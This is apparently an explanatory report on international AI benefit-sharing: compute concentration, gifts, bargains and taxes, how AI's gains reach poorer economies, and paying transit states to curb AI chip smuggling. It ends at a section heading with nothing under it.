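# International benefit-sharing for AI: chip-access deals, taxes on trade, and why wealthier countries gain more

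## What governments could share, and why

International benefit-sharing for AI is the deliberate effort to bring other countries more of AI's economic and social benefits than markets would. Governments, companies and international bodies might send money, subsidise computing power (compute), cut the price of AI systems for poorer users, or offer any of these to a government in exchange for something it does. A government can also act on its own by taxing the AI companies that sell in its market or the rich economies that buy its goods. Most of these ideas are still proposals. A few pledges and bilateral deals exist, but Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute), found none large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

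GovAI's definition covers any effort "to support and accelerate international access" to what AI yields, whether that is income or some wider good to society. It does not require the result to be fair or the recipient to be poor. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as the fair distribution of AI's gains under conditions of safety, and one of its three pillars is keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A large allocation of chips to a wealthy Gulf monarchy is benefit-sharing under GovAI's definition, but under the narrower one somebody would first have to show that it was fair. GovAI's definition is better for studying who gains, because a definition that requires fairness excludes unequal deals before anyone has measured them.

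### Where the income arises

An AI service reaches its user through a chain of companies. One designs the chips, another fabricates them, a third houses them in data centres, and a developer trains and runs the model. Each keeps a margin, and governments collect a share by taxing profits, wages and property, mostly where those companies are resident or own assets.

Very few countries have a place on that chain. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that count covers data centres of every kind, so the location of AI chips is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses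 customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

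American model developers lead Chinese ones by much more in revenue than in number of notable models. Stanford HAI lists 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dennis and colleagues use the term frontier AI states for the countries that host developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 they named the United States and China, with France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as possible later entrants. Other countries mostly adapt models that foreign developers have released for download, or train smaller ones. In June 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 national projects to train smaller models, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

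An Oxford study found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually no such compute in more than 150, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* cites another figure from the Oxford Internet Institute, that 34 countries host AI compute the public can rent and only 24 of them have enough to train models. The World Bank's *Compute* uses a cruder but broader measure, the number of secure internet servers. In 2024 the United States had 50% of the world's total, other high-income countries had 41%, and everyone else had 9%. Per head, the United States had 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. Most of these servers have nothing to do with AI, so the ratios reflect general digital poverty more than access to chips.

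How much a country gains from AI depends on whether it hosts or supplies the industry, not only on its wealth. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, judged that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together hold less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. It found no major known concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. South Korea still earns a great deal from AI because it sells the memory chips that AI servers need. The trade insurer Allianz Trade put year-on-year export growth in the first two months of 2026 at 105% for South Korea and 62% for Taiwan, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Countries that neither host nor supply the industry have the weakest claim on AI's income. Their governments have little to tax except their residents' use of AI and the goods their countries sell to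 richer economies.

### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues sort what could be shared into three categories, which correspond to the inputs, the products and the profits of the industry.

**Development resources** are the inputs for building AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train models. One proposal is a shared pool of compute modelled on CERN, the European laboratory where many states jointly fund particle physics that none would fund alone. Users would apply for time on the machines, and the pool could favour work that benefits low- and middle-income countries. The weakness is that the resources depend on each other, so chips are of little use to a country without engineers, who can do little without reliable electricity.

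**Access to finished systems** means making existing models cheaper or easier to use. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. That is about a tenth of the estimated $78 million of compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Price is a barrier to access. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country.

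Governments could share the **financial proceeds** of AI. The simplest way, which needs no new institution, is for a frontier AI state to tax its AI companies' profits and raise its foreign aid budget. Companies could also pledge profits directly, or governments could set up a fund. The record on foreign aid is discouraging. Rich countries accepted a target of 0.7% of national income decades ago, but only five of 31 OECD members exceeded it in 2023.

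Cash is the most flexible of the three because recipients can spend it on chips, subscriptions or clinics. In a summary with the same title as the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that money may not help a country that wants a say in how AI develops. Sharing chips and know-how addresses that wish but raises security concerns, because the hardware that trains a crop-disease model can also train a dangerous one.

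### Motives, and how they change the design

What a government prefers to share depends on why it is sharing. One motive is growth and development, because nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI's gains may reach them late or not at all. Another is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. Governments have begun to spend on this themselves, under the name of AI sovereignty, though very unevenly. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, compared with 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 2 in South Asia.

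The remaining motive is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may share in order to win allies, open markets for its companies, bring others into safety agreements, or persuade a government to enforce its trade restrictions. It may also hope to slow an AI race, since a state guaranteed a share of the benefits might have less reason to rush out risky systems of its own. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could instead intensify the race, because giving technology to a lagging state may bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

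A donor's motives can change which countries receive its money. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and two possible recipients. Country A has 50 million people, an average income of $900 a year and no part in the chip trade. Country B has 10 million people, an average income of $40,000 and a busy port through which restricted AI chips leak to a rival power. A donor that cares about growth might weight each country by its population divided by its income per head, which would give A about $995 million and B about $4.5 million. A donor that cares about security would pay to stop leaks. A has none, so B could receive the whole billion, even though its average income is more than forty times A's. Both allocations are reasonable given the donors' aims, but poor countries tend to have little to offer a donor seeking security. A donor that cares about self-determination would focus more on the form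 of the aid than the amounts, and would fund engineers and machines under local control before subscriptions.

### Gifts, bargains and taxes

Value can cross a border as a gift, as a bargain or as a tax. The difference lies in who decides the amount.

With a gift, the donor decides. Foreign aid is the usual example, and its size depends on the politics of the donor country.

In a bargain, each side gives something up, and how much depends on what it could get elsewhere. Compute suits bargains well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large installations are detectable, a seller can exclude particular buyers, anyone can measure the quantity, and a handful of companies control supply. Data and trained models have few of these properties because they are so easy to copy. In an early case, an Emirati firm agreed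 to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times report cited in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*.

Much of the bargaining over chips starts from **export controls**, rules that require a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips bound for China. Smugglers evade them by routing chips through a **transit state**, a third country where the purchase looks legitimate. In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it is far from proof, because customs records also differ for innocent reasons.

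The price of getting a transit state to stop the traffic depends on its **outside option**, meaning what it gets if there is no deal. Say the trade brings the state $100 million a year in fees, jobs and business, and the country that imposed the controls would pay up to $400 million a year to end it. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off, and an even split of the gain gives a payment of $250 million. If the transit state's outside option rises to $200 million, the even-split payment rises to $300 million, but the number of poor people in the country has no effect on the payment in this calculation.

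With a tax, the receiving government decides, and no donor has to agree. An **export tax** falls on goods or services as a country sells them abroad, and an **import tariff** on those it buys from abroad. The catch is that the party that hands over the money may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the question of who does **incidence**, and the answer depends on **elasticity**, the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small tax in a competitive market, and ignoring signs, the textbook rule is:

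buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a country exports a mineral at $100 a unit to an AI-rich economy, one whose income has risen greatly because it owns or hosts advanced AI, and adds a $10 tax. If foreign buyers have few substitutes, their demand elasticity might be 0.5, and the mines' supply elasticity might be 2. Buyers then bear 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the tax. They pay $108 and the mines keep $98, so most of the revenue comes from abroad. If buyers can easily switch to another country's mineral, their demand elasticity might be 8, and their share of the tax falls to 20%. The mines then lose $8 a unit, so the government is mostly taxing its own people.

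The same rule makes tariffs a doubtful way for a small country to tax foreign wealth. If a foreign supplier charges one price worldwide and will not lower it for a small market, supply to that market is almost perfectly elastic, and local buyers bear nearly the whole tariff.

In the favourable mineral case, the country also improves its **terms of trade**, the price of what it sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys. Each unit exported sells for 8% more, so it buys 8% more imports if import prices have not changed. AI-rich economies could raise other countries' terms of trade without a tax, by buying more of their exports.

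### Can sharing make a country dependent?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that "sharing" is the right word. They argue that it may mirror dependency, and that talk of "benefits" ignores the extractive origins of the profits. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China to turn benefit-sharing into a form of soft power that strengthens both. As evidence, they cite older regimes in which countries that give foreign researchers access to their genetic resources rarely get the resulting medicines, and most nations have been left behind in space exploration despite the promise that it would serve all humankind. They describe these cases briefly and without figures. In both, the benefits failed to arrive, which is a different problem from recipients becoming dependent on benefits they do receive.

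Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing AI could give a supplier's government leverage over the recipient. A government might build its public services on a foreign AI system, and the supplier's government could later threaten to cut off access unless the recipient changes a policy. The terms of the offer might also bar the recipient from developing competing models. In the most troubling case, a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. The restriction leaves the other country worse off without a deal, so a poor deal looks acceptable.

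The case for sharing, despite the dependence it creates, is that countries do not become independent by refusing it. Those without data centres already rent compute from American or Chinese firms, with costs and political conditions attached. Even a national data centre usually runs on American technology, so, as CNAS points out, building one only shifts the dependence from cloud providers to technology suppliers. Poor countries will often depend on foreign technology either way, but they would benefit more with sharing.

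The form of the transfer matters a great deal. A supplier can switch off cloud credits or model access overnight, but nobody can take back cash already spent on a power line. A country's own tax revenue doesn't depend on a donor's goodwill, though trading partners may retaliate. Wiaterek and Snoeij do not reject sharing either, but they want countries with market power to demand better terms. They suggest India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market. That may well work for India, but most of the 150 countries with virtually no AI compute have no market of that size to bargain with.

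## How AI's gains reach countries that do not build it

A country with no AI companies and little bargaining power will still grow richer or poorer because of AI. Its people will use AI services, its exporters will gain or lose customers, and the prices of what it buys abroad will change. Any benefit-sharing scheme comes on top of these effects. A grant worth 1% of a country's income adds to the gain if AI has already raised that income by 3%, but makes up only half the loss if AI has cut it by 2%.

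### Six channels

The most direct gain goes to users. A shop that uses AI to write its adverts or check its accounts spends less time on both. A country's gain is roughly the share of its income spent on tasks AI helps with, multiplied by the saving on those tasks. If tasks worth 10% of income become 20% cheaper, the gain is about 2% of income.

Income figures leave out some of AI's benefits. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message and costs about $5 per student to run. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised maths scores by roughly a year of learning. GDP includes the $5 spent on each student but not the value of what they learned, at least until they start work.

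Other countries' use of AI can also reduce a country's export income. Many poorer countries sell services such as call centres and back-office work to richer ones, and the World Bank reports that these countries face growing pressure as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose such exports are worth 8% of a country's income, and AI lets foreign customers get the work done for a quarter less. Exporters have to match that price to keep their contracts, so the country loses a quarter of 8%, or about 2% of its income. That would cancel the whole gain to users in the earlier example. The loss would be smaller if workers quickly found other jobs that paid nearly as well. If the customers left altogether and the workers stayed unemployed, the loss could approach 8%.

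AI can make exporters more productive without making them better off. AI assistance made customer-support agents in the Philippines 15% more productive on average, according to a study cited in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). That cuts the labour cost of each call by about 13%. The Philippines keeps the saving if the price of a call holds, but the saving goes to customers abroad if competition between outsourcing firms pushes the price down by the same amount.

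Remittances, the money migrants send home, could fall too. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, a magazine essay on automation and the global poor, predicts that voters in rich countries will lose their main economic reason to accept immigrants once labour is no longer scarce. Fewer migrants would mean less money sent home, though the essay doesn't discuss remittances. The timing is uncertain because today's AI is better at office work than at jobs many migrants do, such as building houses and caring for the elderly. A boom in AI-rich economies could raise demand for that work for some years before robots can do it.

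Countries can also gain by owning shares in foreign AI companies, but this mostly helps countries that are already rich. Suppose a country's foreign shares are worth as much as its annual income, a tenth of them are in AI companies, and AI raises the return on that tenth by five percentage points. The country would gain 0.5% of its income each year. Under the same assumptions, a poor country whose foreign shares are worth 2% of its income would gain 0.01%.

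AI-rich economies will also buy more of the things AI can't make. Poorer countries export many of these, including some of the minerals AI hardware requires, so the price of their exports could rise. But higher demand can also raise food and fuel prices, which hurts countries that import them.

Finally, countries pay for the AI they import through subscriptions and usage fees, and they need export earnings to cover them. How much they pay depends on competition. A provider with no rivals could charge nearly as much as its customers save, while a business that runs a freely downloadable model pays only for computing power.

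### Adding the channels up

Combining the channels gives a rough formula for the baseline, with everything measured as a percentage of national income:

change in income ≈ (task share × saving) + (export share × change in export prices) − (import share × change in import prices) + (remittance share × change in remittances) + extra income from foreign shares − payments for AI

The table applies it to two invented countries. Both pay a fifth of what they save on tasks to foreign AI providers.

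| Channel | Outsourcing exporter | Mineral exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on tasks | +2.0 (10% × 20%) | +0.6 (3% × 20%) |
| Office work sold abroad | −2.0 (8% × 25%) | none |
| Minerals sold abroad | none | +1.5 (15% × 10%) |
| Food and fuel bought abroad | −0.5 (10% × 5%) | −0.3 (6% × 5%) |
| Remittances | −0.4 (8% × 5%) | −0.1 (2% × 5%) |
| Foreign AI shares | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Payments for AI | −0.4 | −0.1 |
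| **Total, % of income** | **−1.3** | **+1.6** |

The outsourcing exporter gains over three times as much from using AI but still ends up poorer. Its result depends mostly on how far the price of office work falls. If that price fell by about 9% instead of 25%, the country would break even.

These percentages can be large compared with any plausible aid budget. A country of 50 million people with an average income of $900 has a national income of $45 billion, so each 1% is worth $450 million a year.

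### What economists estimate

No published estimate covers all six channels. In the fullest attempt, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and other economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled how much AI would raise output in different groups of countries over ten years.

The IMF classes a job as highly exposed to AI if the abilities it requires overlap with AI's more than the median occupation's do. It estimates that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. These figures include both jobs that AI may take over and jobs that it may make more productive.

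The World Bank estimates in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. On these figures, poorer countries face about a third of the risk and have almost as much to gain, but they will gain only if their workers can use AI.

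Cerutti and colleagues allow for that by scaling each region's productivity gain:

productivity gain = American gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure and preparedness are measured relative to the United States. Preparedness comes from an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries average about 0.35. Access is 1 for a country that can get all the AI technology it needs. Because the three terms are multiplied, a country with the same access as the United States but half its exposure and half its preparedness gets a quarter of the US productivity gain.

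The American gain is itself very uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues use 1.5% over ten years in a low case and 4.3% in a high case. Other economists' estimates differ even more, though they also multiply tasks by savings, as in the worked sum. Daron Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 4.6% of tasks, saving 27% on labour. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30% of tasks and a 40% saving. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the gains are about 0.7% and 6.8%.

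The IMF team then put the regional gains into a model of the world economy in which countries trade, borrow and invest. The table shows the rise in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
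| Emerging markets in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Every region gains, but as a share of GDP the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. The gap in dollars is far larger because the American economy is much bigger.

Two further scenarios are closer to what benefit-sharing might change. In one, export restrictions or shortages cut access to 0.5 in low-income countries and in every emerging market except China. These countries' GDP gains in the high case fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lose more than the poorest countries because they were better prepared to use the technology. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the scenario shows how much access could matter, not how restricted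 it is.

In the other scenario, every emerging and low-income country becomes as well prepared as the best in its group. For low-income countries, that means a rise from 0.38 to 0.48 on the index. The gap with rich countries narrows but remains large.

The model leaves out many of the ways poorer countries could lose from AI. It has no unemployment, and workers move freely between industries. AI only raises productivity and never replaces particular workers, so the model excludes cases such as an American company cancelling its contract with a call centre in Manila. Countries also get their productivity gains without paying foreign providers. There is no foreign ownership, so the model omits the profits that rich countries would earn from AI companies abroad. These omissions probably make the estimates for low-income countries too high, although leaving out gains to health and learning, which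 GDP misses, has the opposite effect.

A country's currency normally gains value in real terms when its exporting industries become more productive. Cerutti and colleagues, however, expect AI to raise productivity more in services that rich countries mostly sell at home, such as healthcare and education. In their model, those services become cheaper, which slightly weakens rich countries' currencies in real terms. Poorer countries could then buy rich countries' goods more cheaply, but their own exporters would face tougher competition.

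More recent work has not replaced these estimates. In June 2026 the World Bank still cited the IMF paper as one of the few to cover poorer economies. The Bank's own scenarios add between 0.6 and about 1.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth until 2039. The boost is the same for rich and poor countries, which the Bank calls especially optimistic for the poor ones.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also expects advanced economies to be better placed to gain from AI in the near term. Its bulletin *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) stresses how much emerging markets differ from each other. Its study *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* found that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain the most. Countries that depend more on farming than on office work therefore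 start at a disadvantage, however good their governments' policies are.

### Who uses AI so far

Use is much more unequal than exposure. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about one person in four in low-income countries was online in 2022, so 0.7% of internet users there is about two in every thousand people. These figures leave out rival chatbots, which matters especially for China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

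AI has spread between countries faster than earlier technologies. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, over 70% of its traffic came from the United States, and within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. About three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so their traffic per person was still below the world average. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

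Businesses in developing countries have narrowed the gap in AI use with wealthier countries more than individuals have. The World Bank found that adoption among firms in developing countries had risen sharply to match the rate in the United States. But its survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and most people in poor countries work on small farms or in informal businesses. The gap is also wider for more complex uses of AI. Jobs in poorer countries are less suited to AI, but that explains only part of the lag, so even workers whose jobs suit AI are less likely to use it there.

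### Can poor countries leapfrog?

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of technology that richer countries went through. The best-known example is mobile phones, which many African countries adopted without first building extensive landline networks. Kenya's M-Pesa let people send and save money by phone without a bank account. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of poverty. Cerutti and colleagues cite M-Pesa as a reason for hope about AI, along with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly built an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals used.

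Sceptics think AI is a poor match for the precedent of mobile networks. One mast could serve a district that had no telephone lines, whereas AI needs electricity and internet access to be there already. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Some 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline.

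AI systems also tend to work less well outside the settings they were developed for. One medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests when used in Nigeria. A system that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected over a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, and adapting them may never be profitable.

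The sceptics' most important objection is that poor people often face obstacles other than a lack of information, and removing one obstacle may achieve very little while others remain. M-Pesa worked because the obstacle was the lack of bank branches. But a program that finds a tumour early does little for a patient who can't afford chemotherapy, and a farmer who gets excellent advice may have no credit to buy the fertiliser it recommends.

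The World Bank accepts most of these facts and is still optimistic, because using AI requires far less capital than building it. Many useful tools are small. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf, runs offline on a phone and has proved more accurate than agricultural extension officers. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

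Capable models have also quickly become smaller and cheaper to use. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. By 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone or laptop. The price of the same amount of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents. But poor countries depend partly on developers elsewhere releasing their models openly. The share of notable new models released this way has been falling since 2020, so free models may not keep up with the best ones.

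The small tools get around poor infrastructure fairly well, but they do much less about other obstacles. Trials show that particular tools can teach maths or identify a diseased leaf, but the World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find. According to its report, only 0.2% of articles on AI in healthcare measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The gains from AI are therefore likely to be real but uneven, and largest where the main shortage is of advice or expertise.

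Some people also see an advantage in adopting AI later, because late adopters can see how other countries deal with job losses, copy the policies that work, and buy cheaper and better products. This is a reasonable argument for governments that can't afford many failed projects, but it depends on AI's harms reaching their countries as late as its benefits do.

A joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank covered 135 countries and about two-thirds of global employment. It suggests that in developing economies, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while those it could help often lack reliable internet, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. Disruption could therefore reach these economies before the gains do.

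Late adopters may also pay more to borrow. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models Asian economies and finds that advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and grow faster immediately. Emerging economies wait longer, and rising costs of capital slow their growth in the meantime. The divergence is temporary in the model but could last a long time.

### Does automation remove the export route out of poverty?

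The Argument points out that almost every country that has become rich since the Industrial Revolution began by making clothes and textiles. Sewing needs simple machines and many workers, and even a badly paid factory job can be better than subsistence farming. Countries then moved on to more complicated products, and each newcomer learned from the ones before it, so Japan industrialised faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still.

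All of these countries depended on selling the products of cheap labour to rich customers. If robots could make socks more cheaply than people, robots would make all of them, because hardly anyone cares who made their socks. Poor countries would be left exporting natural resources. The income from those exports goes to whoever controls the government. If mines no longer needed many workers, rulers would have little reason to share it, and their rivals would have a strong incentive to attempt a coup.

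The argument depends on robots being cheaper than some of the world's lowest-paid workers, which is a hard condition to meet. Suppose a sewing robot costs $20,000, lasts five years and does the work of one person. At $4,000 a year before power and repairs, it is much cheaper than an American worker paid $30,000. To be cheaper than garment workers paid $1,800, it would have to do the work of more than two of them. Factories in poor countries could therefore survive long after robots had taken over similar work in rich ones.

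An AI system may be able to answer a customer's question for a few cents, so even very low wages may not protect office jobs. Exporting call-centre and back-office services therefore looks like a more fragile route today than exporting garments.

So far the evidence of damage is limited. The World Bank found that ChatGPT had displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries had grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. The effects in South Asia were strongest among globally connected firms, where losses from automation abroad would appear first. These findings are about chatbots and provide little evidence about robots. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Cristian Alonso and other economists in which robots that replace unskilled labour can reduce GDP in developing countries.

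The Argument's essay is pessimistic, but it describes a way poor countries might still gain. Cheap AI could lower the cost of education, healthcare and technical expertise, and these countries could build industries that serve their own people instead of foreign customers. This might work in India or Indonesia, which have large domestic markets. It would be much harder for a country of 50 million people earning $900 a year each, whose total annual income is less than the United States produces in a day.

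## Paying governments to stop chip smuggling

Transit states have bargaining power that most countries outside the AI industry lack. They could help the United States by clamping down on chip smuggling and ask for something in return. A restraint payment is the money, compute or access that a government receives for preventing smuggling.

The United States would almost certainly be the one paying. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, describes the American aim as keeping China from computing power that could give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. American officials can prosecute exporters at home, but they can't raid a warehouse in Malaysia or inspect a data centre in Singapore unless the local government agrees.

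### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a plan to pay a transit state a fixed sum for stopping chip smuggling, but several authors have proposed something similar. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on using benefits as a bargaining tool, suggests that the United States could give key states in the AI supply chain protection and "financial benefits" in return for secure supplies and "stronger sanctions and export controls against competitors". Its example is Taiwan, which makes the chips, rather than a transit state.

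*The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposes that the United States help build data centres in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and provide cheap loans and software for public services. The recipients would make "narrow but meaningful commitments in return, including alignment on export controls". They would also secure their data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. The main purpose is to win these markets before Chinese companies do, so restraint on chips is only part of what the United States would ask for.

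*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that commit to handling chips safely and securely, and prove that they comply, could buy large amounts of the most advanced ones. Because they would pay the market price, this access is worth most to countries with money to spend.

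The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was sceptical of bargaining country by country, warning that the American government lacked the staff for dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. It expected either a logjam or lopsided deals that "give away valuable technology in exchange for illusory trade concessions". A promise to stop smuggling could easily be such a concession, because smuggling is hard to measure.

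### How many chips get through

Researchers measure smuggled compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling. The first starts with publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 units. It discounts that total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the traffic, which gives roughly 530,000 units. The second multiplies the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the volume each one handles, which gives roughly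 700,000.

Two earlier studies produced somewhat lower figures. The table shows the number of chips of all types, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement among the three estimates is limited evidence because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built its projection on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. All three also depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed. The most important guess is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

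Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 units to 480,000, because more chips were smuggled and more of them were new models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tougher controls, estimates that the chips smuggled in 2024 were worth $5–7 billion.

The largest criminal case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors charged three people associated with the company in March 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary that was sending them on to China, including $510 million that arrived there in April and May 2025. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company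 over another $300 million of servers.

American officials say they have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, but the announcement of the criminal investigation included no charges. Prosecutors have also demanded information from Nvidia, which they regard as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

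### What the transit state would do

Customs officers can check servers as they arrive and leave, and licensing officials can check whether a buyer has a plausible use for its order. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the intermediary had nowhere to store or use the quantity it was buying, which a visit to its premises might have revealed.

Inspectors can also count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with import records. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, but a government could require the company to account for them.

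Finally, prosecutors can charge the brokers. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the authorities have to act before the chips cross the border. Singapore's police have already helped with such work by joining American officials for an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

A country that stops chip smuggling loses the income from the trade, including warehouse fees, brokers' profits, wages and the taxes on all of them. Its government also pays for inspectors, and honest importers face delays. Much of the lost income would have gone to private firms, but the payment for stopping the smuggling goes to the treasury. The government can therefore gain from the deal while some businesses and officials lose, which gives them a reason to obstruct it.

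Cooperating with the United States could also annoy China. When the United States tightened its chip rules for five countries in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry signaled that it might retaliate, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The threat was directed at the United States, but a transit state that sells a lot to China would have to consider that China might retaliate against it too.

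The deal must also specify whether it covers only chips smuggled into China or also Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Epoch AI's estimates cover only chips that physically enter China. A country that promises to stop smuggling gives up much less than one that also promises to turn away Chinese cloud customers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba already use large volumes of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia.

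### What the payment would be

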